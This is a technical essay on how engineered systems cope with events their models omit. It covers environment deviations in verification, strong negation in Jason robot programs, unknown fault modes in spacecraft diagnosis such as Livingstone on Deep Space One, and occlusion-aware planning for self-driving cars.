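If a false assumption makes a guarantee inapplicable, an obvious remedy is to assume less. The engineers could drop A and let the door open and shut at any time. Suppose each of the four events happens once. Since the robot departs only while the door is open, two orders are possible:

door_opens, departs, door_shuts, arrives

door_opens, departs, arrives, door_shuts

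A allowed only the second. Without A, the model checker examines both and returns the first as a counterexample to P. The engineers can still prove that the robot departs only when it believes the door is open, but they can no longer prove P, the property they wanted. They might be able to prove a version of P if they change the program or the door, for instance by adding a sensor that stops the door when something is in the way.

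Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, make this approach systematic by calculating how far the environment can depart from its model before a property fails. They define a deviation as a set of extra transitions

d ⊆ Q × Act × Q,

where Q is the set of states in the environment model and Act is the set of actions. Each transition in d takes the environment from one state to another by an action. A system tolerates d if it still satisfies the property after someone adds those transitions to the model. The method finds every largest tolerable set that also respects any physical constraints the engineer has supplied.

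Meira-Góes and colleagues' main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses that killed several patients. In the normal workflow, a nurse types the beam mode, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and fires. The safety property is that the machine fires X-rays only when the flattener component is in place. Standard model checking shows that the Therac-25 is safe if nurses follow this workflow. When the researchers allowed deviations from the workflow, they found that the machine tolerated strictly fewer of them than a model of the earlier Therac-20. The comparison exposed a critical software bug that model checking had not revealed under the original assumption. Once the researchers fixed the bug, the two machines were equally robust.

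A system that tolerates a deviation for one property also tolerates it for any weaker property, but may not for a stronger one. For the Therac-25, a designer might strengthen the original property by also requiring a second component, the spreader, to be in place for electron beams. Some deviations might then preserve the original property but violate the stronger one. Computing resources also limit verification. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the constraints from the rover's environment model, the model checker ran out of memory. With the constraints, it finished in 51 seconds after examining 10,438 states.

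Every added transition connects states already in the model through an action already in the model. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) keeps the same definition. These methods widen A over a fixed vocabulary, so they address assumption violations but cannot add a term for a novelty outside that vocabulary.

Permissive environment models give some indirect protection against events they have no symbol for. If the model allows a robot to depart and never arrive, the engineers' proofs hold whether the cause is a flat battery or a wet floor. A fully permissive model covers any effect an unlisted event can have on the order of listed events. It still doesn't cover a collision with a bed, because the engineers can't state a property about collisions until they add a symbol for one.

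## Writing beliefs that separate "false" from "unknown"

With strong negation, a robot can distinguish a corridor it has checked and found clear from one it has never looked into. In Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak, the programmer writes ~blocked(c2) for the explicit belief that c2 is not blocked, and "not blocked(c2)" for negation as failure. As Bordini and Hübner (2007) explain in *Jason*, a programmer who wants the closed-world assumption need only leave ~ out of the program and the sensor reports.

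### Two guards on the same move

A Jason plan has a triggering event, a context that must hold before the plan applies, and a body of actions and goals. These two plans respond to the goal of entering a corridor C and differ only in the context, which acts as a guard:

```
+!enter(C) : not blocked(C)  <- move(C).

+!enter(C) : ~blocked(C)     <- move(C).
```

Suppose the robot is in c1 and adopts the goal of entering c2, but its camera has never pointed at c2, so it has no belief about whether c2 is blocked. With the plan that uses "not blocked(C)", the interpreter searches for blocked(c2) and finds nothing, so the context holds and the robot moves. With the plan that uses ~blocked(C), the interpreter searches for ~blocked(c2) and finds nothing, so the plan does not apply.

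The robot then stays in c1 without waiting for evidence. According to the Jason FAQ, a goal with no applicable plan fails. The interpreter generates a failure event, and if no plan handles that event, it discards the whole intention and prints a message. If the camera reports ~blocked(c2) a second later, the robot has already dropped the delivery. A programmer who wants the robot to wait has to write a plan for waiting.

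*Programming Multi-Agent Systems in AgentSpeak Using Jason* (Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge, 2007) uses both guards for a rover that examines rocks. One version of the plan requires `not battery_charge(low)` and another requires `~battery_charge(low)`. If the battery gauge is dead, the rover sets off for the rock only under the first version.

Since an agent can hold blocked(c2), ~blocked(c2), neither or both, there are four cases:

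| Evidence about c2 | Beliefs held | not blocked(c2) | ~blocked(c2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an obstruction | blocked(c2) | Robot stays | Robot stays |
| Against | ~blocked(c2) | Robot moves | Robot moves |
| Neither | None | Robot moves | Robot stays |
| Both | blocked(c2), ~blocked(c2) | Robot stays | Robot moves |

The last row can occur because Jason doesn't check beliefs for consistency. If the camera reports that c2 is clear and a porter sends a message that it is blocked, the robot stores both. The guard ~blocked(c2) then lets the robot drive into a corridor it also believes is blocked, so strong negation is the more dangerous guard when evidence conflicts. A cautious programmer therefore requires both ~blocked(C) and not blocked(C).

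### A plan that goes and looks

The test "not blocked(C) & not ~blocked(C)" succeeds only when the robot has no evidence either way, so it can trigger a plan to get some:

```
+!enter(C) : ~blocked(C) & not blocked(C)
   <- move(C).

+!enter(C) : not blocked(C) & not ~blocked(C)
   <- look(C);
      !enter(C).

+!enter(C) : blocked(C)
   <- !call_porter(C).
```

The action look(C) points the camera from the doorway into the corridor, and the robot then retries the goal with whatever the camera reported. Exactly one of the three plans applies in each of the four cases, and the robot calls a porter when reports conflict. Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge use the same test for an agent that is leaving home and doesn't know whether it is raining. The agent opens the curtains in one version and asks its mother in another.

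This program can still go wrong in two ways. If the camera fails and reports nothing, the robot looks into the corridor forever, so the programmer should limit the number of attempts and then have the robot ask a person. The program can also go wrong if an old plan with the guard "not blocked(C)" is left higher up in the file. When the robot has no evidence, both that plan and the looking plan apply. By default Jason takes the one that comes first in the file, so the robot would move without looking.

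### Three decisions for each predicate

A designer has to decide what the robot should do without evidence, who will supply evidence that the predicate is false, and how long a belief should last. For the delivery robot the answers might be as follows, with times that are only illustrative:

| Predicate | With no evidence | Source of negative evidence | When the belief expires |
|---|---|---|---|
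| blocked(C) | Look before moving | Camera, after scanning all of C | After 30 seconds |
| open(door) | Treat the door as shut | Door controller | After 2 seconds without a report |
| delivered(M) | Treat M as undelivered | None needed; the robot makes and logs every delivery | Never |

Negation as failure is fine for delivered(M), because the robot's own log is complete. It is also fine for open(door), because the robot stays in place when that belief is missing. Only blocked(C) needs strong negation, because otherwise the robot would move forward when it had no evidence that C was blocked.

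Negative evidence takes extra work because most detectors report only what they find. An obstacle detector that reports nothing may be facing a clear corridor or have lost power. Bordini and Hübner leave it to the environment's programmer to supply negative reports such as ~q(b) alongside the positive ones. Jason also labels each belief with its source, so a designer can write a guard that accepts ~blocked(C) only from the robot's own sensors, not from another agent's message.

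A robot with the guard "~blocked(c2)" looks again when that belief expires, because it no longer knows whether c2 is clear, but a robot with the guard "not blocked(c2)" treats the corridor as clear when blocked(c2) expires. The belief blocked(c2) can disappear even without an expiry time, because Jason by default updates perceived beliefs to match the current sensor reports. If the robot sees a bed in c2 and then turns its camera away, it loses the only belief that was keeping it out of the corridor. The programmer can prevent this by having the robot store its own note of the bed, but must then decide when to delete the note.

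### Declaring knowledge complete in one place

A camera that has scanned a whole corridor supports a negative conclusion about everything it would have seen there. One Jason rule can express this:

```
~blocked(C) :- scanned(C) & not blocked(C).
```

The rule makes the closed-world assumption for corridors the robot has scanned and leaves the rest open. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a planner called XII around statements of this kind, which they call local closed-world information, or LCW. XII controlled a software robot that carried out tasks by typing UNIX commands. It kept one database of facts and another of formulas LCW(Φ), where LCW(Φ) means that every true instance of Φ is already in the database of facts. To find the truth value of a statement, XII looked it up in three steps:

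1. If the database of facts lists the statement as true or false, return that value.
2. If it does not, but the LCW formulas cover the statement, return false.
3. Otherwise, return unknown.

For example, the command `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. After running it in /tex, the agent can add LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)) and conclude that any file missing from the list is not in /tex. The agent could not store those negative facts individually, because there are infinitely many names that no file in /tex has.

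Actions can cancel such a statement. Suppose the agent has recorded the length of every file in /papers, so that it holds

LCW(parent.dir(f, /papers) ∧ length(f, n)).

If it then compresses one file, that file's length becomes unknown, and the statement that it knows all the lengths is no longer true. Moving in a new file of unknown length has the same effect, but moving a file out leaves the statement true. XII checked its plans for steps like these. When it found one, it could reorder the steps, measure the new file, or make sure the affected file was outside the directory. In the hospital, a robot that opens the lift to let a porter into c2 should delete scanned(c2) as part of the same plan.

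The porter may also come in without the robot's help. Golden and colleagues assumed that no unobserved outside events would invalidate the agent's information, which is reasonable for a file system with little outside activity but not for a corridor. They relaxed this assumption in their software robot by giving expiry times to both facts and LCW statements.

LCW statements also save time, because an agent can use them to determine when to stop looking. On 22 problems, of which 13 were solvable, the software robot with LCW executed 55 steps and used 109 seconds of processor time. Without LCW it executed 724 steps, used 966 seconds and ran out of time on eight problems. The difference was smaller on 14 problems that were all solvable, where the robot used 94 seconds with LCW and 160 without it. Golden and colleagues explain that without LCW the robot responded to unachievable goals with a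 massive search, repeating observations to look for new information. Maintaining the LCW statements added less than 15% to the computation for each plan the robot considered.

*Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) later gave a sound, complete and tractable inference method for such statements, which includes the earlier method as a special case.

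### Objects that nobody has named

Strong negation and LCW formulas help with missing facts, but a robot may also not know which objects exist. Suppose its goal is to report every patient who has fallen in c2. If the planner's list of objects includes no fallen patients and the planner treats that list as complete, the goal counts as already met and the best plan is to do nothing.

XII could handle goals about "every" object in two ways. It could use an action that affects all of them at once, such as the UNIX command that makes every file in a directory readable by a group, without knowing which files are there. Otherwise it first made its knowledge complete by listing the directory, then planned for each file it found. Talamadupula and colleagues developed open-world quantified goals for search-and-rescue robots, which may come across injured people they haven't been told about. Such a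 goal specifies a kind of object, where to look for it and what to do about each one found. The planner assumes that an object may be there, which gives it a reason to include the search in the plan.

Another approach is to assign probabilities to different numbers of objects. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for open-universe models, which are probability models in which the number of objects is unknown and may have no upper bound, and two observations may or may not be of the same object. The paper gives the example of an urn that holds an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour with a 20% chance of error, and puts it back. The task is to infer how many balls the urn holds.

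Suppose the urn holds either one ball or two, with equal probability, and the recorded colours are blue and then green. If both draws picked the same ball, one colour must be wrong, and the probability of this record is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If they picked different balls, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With two balls in the urn, half of all pairs of draws pick the same ball, so the probability of the record is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.205. The probability that the urn holds two balls therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.205 / (0.16 + 0.205), or about 0.56. A robot that sees a trolley in c2 on two rounds could use the same reasoning to estimate whether there are two trolleys.

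This flexibility makes inference computationally demanding. Arora, Braz and colleagues reported in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (2012) that general-purpose methods for open-universe models were far less efficient than those for more restricted languages, and proposed a new sampling method to narrow the gap. The models also leave only the number of objects open. The designer still has to choose the kinds of object and their properties, so the urn model can't represent a cracked ball.

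### Keeping a list of possible worlds

Marking each fact as true, false or unknown doesn't record how the facts are connected. Suppose the designer knows that cleaners are always at work in exactly one of c2 and c3. The robot can mark both cleaning(c2) and cleaning(c3) as unknown, but if it then sees that c2 has no cleaners, it won't conclude that they are in c3 unless someone has written a rule for this.

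Vezina and Esfandiari (2022), in *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason*, extended Jason to draw such conclusions. The programmer lists the possible values of a belief, here with the single line

```
range(cleaning(C)) :- .member(C, [c2, c3]).
```

and the extension generates a possible world for each value. The query cleaning(c2) succeeds if it is true in every remaining world, ~cleaning(c2) if it is false in every one, and possible(cleaning(c2)) if it is true in at least one. When the robot learns ~cleaning(c2), the extension deletes the world in which the cleaners are in c2. Only the other world remains, so cleaning(c3) now succeeds.

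Vezina and Esfandiari applied this to a navigation task from the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest, in which an agent has a map but doesn't know its own position on it. On a small example map, the agent perceives an obstacle below it and nothing on the other three sides, which leaves two possible positions. The shortest path to its destination goes left from one and right from the other, so the agent can pick either direction and rule out up and down.

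They also measured computation time on the contest's map, which has 50 × 50 squares and therefore 2,500 worlds, one for each position. Creating the worlds took 14 seconds, updating them after a new perception took 75 milliseconds, and a query took 16 milliseconds. Agents in the contest have four seconds to choose each action, so the agent might miss its first three turns but could then keep up.

These results are encouraging partly because the task suits the method. An agent's position on the map determines everything it perceives, so the number of worlds grows only with the number of squares. But if any combination of corridors can be blocked, each corridor doubles the number of worlds. Twelve corridors give 4,096 worlds, more than the contest map has, and 20 give over a million.

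When new perceptions replace old ones, for example because the agent has moved, the extension goes back to the initial set of worlds and applies only the current beliefs. The agent can therefore become less certain of its position after a move, even if it knew where it started. The extension also can't add worlds while the agent runs, so the developer must anticipate every situation.

### Whether the extra distinctions are worth their cost

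Ten facts that are each true or false have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If each can also be unknown, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and if the robot can also hold contradictory beliefs, as in Jason, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million. A running robot is in only one of these states and stores at most 20 entries, so the extra states barely affect it. They matter for a model checker that has to explore them all, and for engineers who have to test what the robot does in each.

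A planner can sometimes avoid this growth. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) describes a representation of incomplete knowledge that a planner can update after an action in polynomial time, without enumerating the possible worlds. It works even if the set of objects is unknown or infinite, but the actions must be deterministic.

Besides having fewer states, negation as failure needs one plan where the version above needs three, and nobody has to supply negative reports. It also avoids deadlock from missing evidence. If the camera breaks, a robot that requires ~blocked(C) makes no deliveries, and a patient who needs the medicine may be harmed more by that than by a robot driving slowly down an unchecked corridor.

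The main argument for explicit unknowns is that when a belief is missing by mistake, the robot tends to stop instead of going forward. Jason programs don't declare their predicates, so if a programmer misspells a guard as `not bloked(C)`, it always succeeds and the robot never stops for a bed. If the guard is `~bloked(C)`, it never succeeds, so the robot doesn't go forward and someone will notice the fault on the first day. A broken sensor or a lost message has similar effects. With explicit unknowns, anyone reading the program can also see where the robot acts on evidence and where it relies on a default.

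Strong negation is worth using for predicates like blocked(C), where wrongly treating C as clear could hurt someone and a sensor can check whether it is blocked. It adds plans and states for little benefit where the robot already stays still when a belief is missing, or where the robot's own records are complete.

None of this helps with the wet floor, because a programmer can write the test "not wet(c2) & not ~wet(c2)" only after thinking of wet floors. A catch-all category, like the "other" class for objects in Uber's self-driving software, lets a program record that something is there, but someone still has to decide what behavior the program should predict for it.

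## Diagnosing faults that nobody modelled on a spacecraft

Diagnostic programs for spacecraft use a catch-all category for faults that nobody modelled. Engineers can list the usual ways a valve fails, but it may fail in some other way, so they also give it an unknown mode, a state that predicts nothing and therefore fits any observation. Without describing the fault, they give this mode a probability so that the program can compare it with the listed faults.

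### From a wrong reading to a ranked list of explanations

Consistency-based diagnosis searches for assumptions about a machine's components that do not contradict its sensor readings. Suppose a spacecraft has commanded a fuel valve to open, but the flow meter on the line reads half the normal flow. The designer has given the valve two modes: "ok", which lets through the full flow, and "stuck closed", which lets through none. A working meter reads the true flow, and a faulty one may read anything.

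The program begins by predicting what the meter should read. If the valve and the meter are both ok, it should read full flow. If the valve is stuck closed and the meter is ok, it should read zero. The program then compares these predictions with the actual reading, and neither matches. This gives it two conflicts, or sets of assumptions that cannot all be true:

{valve ok, meter ok}

{valve stuck closed, meter ok}

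A candidate explanation assigns one mode to every component, and the program rejects it if it contains a conflict. Here every remaining candidate has a faulty meter, because the valve has no third mode. Conflicts also save computation, because the program can reject every candidate that contains "valve ok" and "meter ok" without checking the other components, even if there are a hundred of them.

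The last step is to rank the survivors. For a candidate C and a reading x, Bayes' rule gives

P(C | x) ∝ P(x | C) × P(C),

where P(C) is the product of the prior probabilities of the modes in C. In 1989, de Kleer and Williams, in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, set P(x | C) to 1 if the candidate predicts the reading, 0 if it contradicts the reading, and 1/m if it does neither, where m is the number of values the reading could take. They acknowledged that these values are not always equally likely. They also acknowledged that components do not always fail independently, although multiplying the priors assumes that they do.

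### Adding a mode that predicts nothing

Early diagnostic programs relied on a list of fault models. De Kleer and Williams describe how these programs took useless measurements or gave up when a fault was not on the list. Later programs modelled only correct behaviour and flagged as possibly faulty any component whose correct behaviour conflicted with the readings. They could handle unforeseen faults, but most of them treated a light bulb as equally likely to burn out and to stay lit with no power. De Kleer and Williams' program, Sherlock, uses fault models where they exist and adds an unknown mode to every component.

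Suppose the valve's unknown mode has a prior probability of 0.0001 and a meter fault has a prior of 0.001. The meter has ten possible readings, so each fault gives a half-flow reading with probability 0.1. The table leaves out candidates with additional faults and the probabilities of the working modes, which are close to 1.

| Candidate | One meter reads half flow | Two independent meters read half flow |
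|---|---|---|
| Valve ok, every meter faulty | 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ | (0.001 × 0.1)² = 10⁻⁸ |
| Valve in unknown mode, every meter ok | 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001 × 0.1 × 1 = 10⁻⁵ |

With one meter, the odds are 10 to 1 that the meter is at fault, a probability of 0.91. If the designer leaves out the unknown mode, that probability becomes 1, because no other explanation remains.

If a second meter gives the same reading, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the unknown valve mode. Two faulty meters would have to show the same wrong value by chance, but two working meters are bound to agree if the valve is letting through half the flow, so in that case the factor of 0.1 appears only once. Without the unknown mode, the program would assign a probability of 1 to both meters having failed, and it would do the same for all ten if ten meters agreed.

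This false certainty arises because the designer assumed that the valve's list of modes was complete, whereas the "faulty meter" mode covers any meter fault by allowing any reading.

The prior for an unknown mode is largely a guess, because nobody can count failures of a kind not yet seen. In this example, the guess matters less than whether the meters are independent. If the prior were a hundred times smaller, the odds would still be 10 to 1 in favour of the valve when two meters agree. But if the meters share a power supply, one fault could make both show the same wrong value. If that fault has a prior of 0.0001, and the chance that the wrong value is half flow is again 0.1, the odds between the power supply and the valve are even.

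An unknown mode becomes less probable when a known fault keeps predicting the readings correctly. De Kleer and Williams used a circuit of three inverters in a row, each of which should turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. After the circuit output a 0 when it should have output a 1, each candidate with one inverter in its unknown mode had a probability of 0.027. If a second test with a different input also gave 0, this probability would fall to 0.014, because the candidates with an inverter's output stuck at one value predicted both results.

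One argument against unknown modes is that they stop a program from proving that a component works by ruling out all its listed faults. The program then needs probabilities to reach a conclusion. De Kleer and Williams report that the researcher Peter Struss opposed both the unknown mode and the use of probabilities, and preferred to introduce fault models only when necessary.

Extra modes also increase the number of candidates, to kⁿ for n components with k modes each, compared with 2ⁿ if each component is simply working or faulty. Sherlock therefore concentrates on the leading candidates, usually about five. It ignores any less than a hundredth as probable as the best, and it can stop once it has covered 75% of the total probability. In the one-meter example, the faulty meter alone accounts for 91%, so Sherlock could stop without considering the valve's unknown mode. It would have to return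 to that mode when the second meter agreed.

### Livingstone and the Remote Agent experiment

Williams and Nayak (*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, 1996) adapted this kind of diagnosis for a spacecraft in operation. Their program, Livingstone, also models how components change mode. For example, a command opens a closed valve, but a failure, which has its own probability, may leave it stuck. After each command, Livingstone predicts the new modes and compares the expected sensor values with the actual ones. If they differ, it searches for the most probable set of changes that explains the readings, then for the optimal commands to achieve the current goal. According to *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998), Livingstone identifies the faulty component, and also identifies the specific failure mode if it has a model of it.

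Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft entering orbit around Saturn. The model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, yet in seven failure scenarios Livingstone checked only 4 to 16 candidates to find the leading explanations. It was usually left with two explanations because the spacecraft had too few sensors to tell them apart. They also tested it on circuits in which every component had an unknown mode. On the largest, with 3,512 components, it checked 71 candidates. These tests measured how much searching Livingstone did, and give little evidence of how well it recognises a fault that nobody has modelled.

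In May 1999 Livingstone flew on NASA's Deep Space One probe as part of the Remote Agent, which also included a planner and an executive program that carried out the plans. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the engineers simulated all the hardware failures, though they looked real to the agent. A two-day run began on 17 May with the camera switch apparently stuck on. The agent could not turn the camera off, so its plan failed and the planner produced another. The agent then photographed asteroids and started the ion engine.

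At about 7 a.m. the next day, the operators realised that the agent had not commanded the engine to stop. Two threads of the executive were each waiting for the other. The code lacked a critical section, a stretch that only one thread may run at a time, so events could occur in an order that led to deadlock. The same two threads had raced thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. By the time the operators stopped the run, the agent had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

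The engineers wrote a patch, but the project decided not to send it to the probe because it had had too little testing. Instead, on 21 May the agent completed the remaining objectives in a new six-hour run with three simulated failures. During this run some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. The agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response. Its record of the spacecraft's state was now wrong, but the mismatch turned out to be harmless.

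The experiment met all its objectives and showed that an agent could diagnose failures and replan aboard a real spacecraft. But the engineers had chosen the simulated failures in advance, so the experiment provides little evidence about unmodelled ones. Both real faults were in software. During the deadlock, the engine received no command to stop, so it kept thrusting, as a working engine should. Livingstone therefore had no discrepancy to diagnose, and an unknown mode for the engine would have made no difference.

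According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, the first Livingstone, the version that flew, was also limited to tracking a single hypothesis, whereas Livingstone 2 tracks several and can revise an earlier diagnosis when new observations arrive. In the fuel-line example, a program with a single hypothesis would conclude after the first reading that the meter was faulty, and would need some way to reconsider after the second.

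### Faults that develop gradually

Livingstone describes a quantity such as flow with a few coarse values, which can hide a slow drift. Engineers usually track continuous quantities with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading from equations and uses the error to correct its estimate. But an unknown mode has no equations, so one component in that mode can prevent the program from building a filter for the whole system.

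*Hybrid Diagnosis with Unknown Behavioral Modes* (Hofbaur and Williams, 2002) avoids this by splitting the system wherever a sensor measures the link between two components. Suppose A feeds B and B feeds C, with sensors on the outputs of B and C. If A is in its unknown mode, the program cannot predict B's input, so it keeps its last estimate of B's internal state and makes it more uncertain at every step. It can still track C by using the measurement of B's output as C's input and allowing for the sensor's noise.

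To compare candidates, the program gives each filter a score of

exp(−r²/2),

where r is the gap between prediction and reading in standard deviations (this is the form for one sensor). It multiplies the scores together. A missing filter gets the maximum score of 1, so an unknown mode loses nothing for failing to predict a reading, unlike in Sherlock, where it loses a factor of m. Only a low prior keeps it from winning every time. If a switch to the unknown mode is 1,000 times less probable than staying in the normal mode, one reading has to be about 3.7 standard deviations from the normal prediction before the unknown mode becomes the better explanation.

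Hofbaur and Williams tested the method on a simulation of a chamber where plants grow for a crew on Mars. Two regulators supply the chamber with carbon dioxide. At minute 700, one of them began to drift open, a fault the program had no model for. At minute 727, the program classified the regulator as being in its unknown mode and kept estimating the state of the rest of the chamber. At minute 900, one of the four banks of lights failed, a fault the program did have a model for, and the program detected it four minutes later.

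From minute 769 the program preferred the mode "stuck open" for the drifting regulator, although the regulator was still moving and did not reach its limit until about minute 800. Even with an unknown mode, a program can mistake a new fault for a known one when the readings are similar enough.

### What to do about the faulty component

An unknown mode can show which component is at fault, but not how to repair it. Livingstone chooses commands by predicting their effects. Its model predicts that a reset will restore a valve's electronics if they are in a failure mode called "resettable". The model predicts nothing about a valve in its unknown mode, so Livingstone cannot find a command that will fix it.

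The spacecraft may still be able to work around the failed component. Williams and Nayak describe an engine that overheats and stops providing thrust. Whatever the cause, the spacecraft can open the valves that lead to its other engine. This works only if there is a spare and the fault stays within the failed part. Later plans must also allow for the loss. In the Remote Agent, as Muscettola and colleagues explain, Livingstone notifies the executive of a permanent fault, and the executive passes the information to the planner, where it can also be used to update the planner's model.

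The method can also miss interactions between components that engineers did not connect in Livingstone's wiring model. Suppose a heater warms the flow meter next to it and makes it read low, but the model doesn't connect the two. The program can diagnose a fault in the valve or the meter, but not in the heater. An astronaut who replaced the meter would get the same wrong reading from the new one. Similarly, if a leak damages two components that the model treats as unconnected, the program treats the damage as two independent failures. If each unknown mode has a prior probability of 0.0001, the prior probability of both is one in 100 million.

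The program can sometimes detect the effect of a connection missing from its model if another sensor provides evidence about the same fact. *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System* (Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The shock of its legs unfolding produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Gomez and colleagues argue that a model-based program could have recognised that the signal was inconsistent with the altimeter reading. The program would have needed to know only that a lander cannot be on the ground and well above it at the same time, not that unfolding legs can trigger the touchdown sensor.

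### Whether on-board diagnosis was worth having

Livingstone 2 flew on a second spacecraft, Earth Observer 1, but no mission then adopted either version for routine use. Kurien and R-Moreno, who had spent several years helping to fly both systems, examined why in *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (2008). They concluded that a technology's net effect on a customer's problems may differ from what people honestly expect based on its capabilities.

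Their later study, *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (Kurien and Moreno, 2010), proposes a way to estimate the value of such a system. An analyst takes a mission that has already flown, estimates the most that a perfect diagnosis and recovery system could have contributed, and works out which events would have to occur for a real system to provide that value. For example, a fault might have to occur, the program identify it, a repair be available on board, and the wait for engineers on Earth harm the mission. If each of these four events had an even chance given the ones before it, the expected benefit would be a sixteenth of the maximum.

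Kurien and Moreno applied the method to the Mars Exploration Rovers and used the results to identify the assumptions that had made their own expectations wrong. One mission cannot settle the question for all spacecraft, but their conclusion is more persuasive because they had worked on the technology. The case is probably weaker still for unmodelled faults, because the program is less likely to have a repair for them.

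Rovers are also harder to diagnose than the spacecraft Livingstone was designed for. Dearden and Clancy, at NASA's Ames Research Center, point out that a rover's performance depends heavily on its surroundings, and that its sensor data vary with both noise and terrain. If a wheel motor draws more current than usual, the motor may be failing or the rover may be climbing a slope.

Gomez and colleagues address a different obstacle, the amount of computing that diagnosis requires on board. Their program, Mini-ME, lists every possible combination of modes before the mission, so during operation it only has to update the probability of each. On a simulated rover power system, it processed a test run in 0.0085 seconds, compared with 1.9 and 6.7 seconds for two programs modelled on Livingstone. However, the test system had only two variables with four modes each, and the approach could be impractical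 for a large system. The simulated Saturn spacecraft, with 80 components, could have around 10⁴³ combinations before the designer removed the impossible ones.

Mini-ME has no unknown mode, but one of its modes can cover some faults that nobody modelled. When Gomez and colleagues added an unexpected electrical load while the rover was driving, the program reported a "higher than expected load". That label fits any cause of extra current, including one nobody has thought of, because a load must be below, at or above the expected level. It does not identify which component is drawing the current.

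## Planning motion around road users the vehicle cannot see

A component in its unknown mode could do anything, which does little to help a program decide what to do next. A motion planner can do better with a road user hidden from the vehicle's sensors, because physics and traffic rules limit where that road user could be. These limits define a reachable set, which contains every state the hidden road user could occupy at a given time. By always staying clear of that set, the vehicle can avoid a collision whether or not anyone is there.

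A planner that considers only detected objects makes a closed-world assumption: it treats the space behind a bus or a building as empty. Human drivers do something similar. *I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) cites a crash survey in which 7.8% of collisions at intersections resulted from a driver's decision to turn with an obstructed view. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions from 2023 and 2024 between driverless Waymo cars and other road users: a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck and a turning car behind an SUV.

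### From the edge of view to a safe stop

Earlier researchers had computed reachable sets for road users whose position and speed the vehicle already knew. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, extended the idea to road users the vehicle has never seen. Their planner repeats four steps every 0.1 seconds:

1. It traces the boundary of the area the sensors can see and marks each place where that boundary cuts across a lane on the map. It drops the edges that cannot matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route.
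2. It places one possible vehicle at each remaining edge. This vehicle may be anywhere along the edge, at any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit.
3. It grows the vehicle's reachable set over time, assuming that it follows its lane, never reverses and accelerates at no more than 10 m/s².
4. It takes the next 0.1 seconds of the trajectory it would like to follow and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. It accepts the result only if the whole path stays clear of every reachable set.

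If no new trajectory passes the check, the car carries out the braking manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which the planner has already verified. By induction, a car that starts with a safe manoeuvre available always has one, as long as other road users keep within the limits. However, a car that stops halfway across another lane may be hit, so before merging or crossing, the planner must check that the car can finish the manoeuvre in time.

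In one simulation, a car approached a main road at 9 m/s while a container hid traffic from the east until the car was about 2 m from merging. The speed limit on the main road was 14 m/s, and a hidden vehicle could be moving 10% faster, at 15.4 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needed 2.25 seconds to stop, and in that time a vehicle at the container's edge could reach any point in the next 35 m of road. Without a check for hidden vehicles, the car kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, then saw a vehicle and braked too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With the check, it slowed in advance and stopped to give way. If the road had been empty, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

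The car also slowed considerably at an empty crossroads where a house hid one of the roads. Orzechowski and colleagues consider this appropriate and point out that the real junction has traffic lights.

### How fast to pass a parked van

The same reasoning gives a speed limit for passing a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian comes into view when the front of the car is a distance d from the line along which the pedestrian is walking, and steps into the car's path T seconds later. The car reacts after r seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a. From speed v, it can stop before the line if

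d ≥ vr + v²/(2a).

If d is smaller than this, the car can instead keep its speed, and its front will pass the line before the pedestrian gets there if

d ≤ vT.

The pedestrian may appear at any moment, so at least one of these conditions has to hold for every value of d. That requires vr + v²/(2a) ≤ vT, and dividing by v gives

v ≤ 2a(T − r).

Suppose the car brakes at a = 7 m/s² after a reaction time of r = 0.3 s, and the gap between the edge of the van and the car's path is 1.5 m. A pedestrian moving at 2 m/s crosses the gap in 0.75 seconds, so the car may drive at up to 6.3 m/s, or about 14 mph. A child running at 4 m/s crosses it in 0.375 seconds, which lowers the limit to about 1 m/s, slower than walking pace. A child running at 5 m/s reaches the car's path just as the car begins to brake, so no driving speed is low enough.

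Doubling the pedestrian's assumed speed therefore cuts the car's speed limit to about a sixth, so the designer's choice of that speed matters a lot. If the car passes half a metre further from the van, its limit rises from 6.3 to 9.8 m/s for the walker and from about 1 to 2.8 m/s for the runner.

The formula assumes that the car keeps its speed whenever it is too close to stop, which few designers would want when a child has just stepped out. A car that brakes every time takes longer to reach the pedestrian's line, and the limit must be halved to a(T − r), or about 3.2 m/s for the walker, to avoid any frontal contact.

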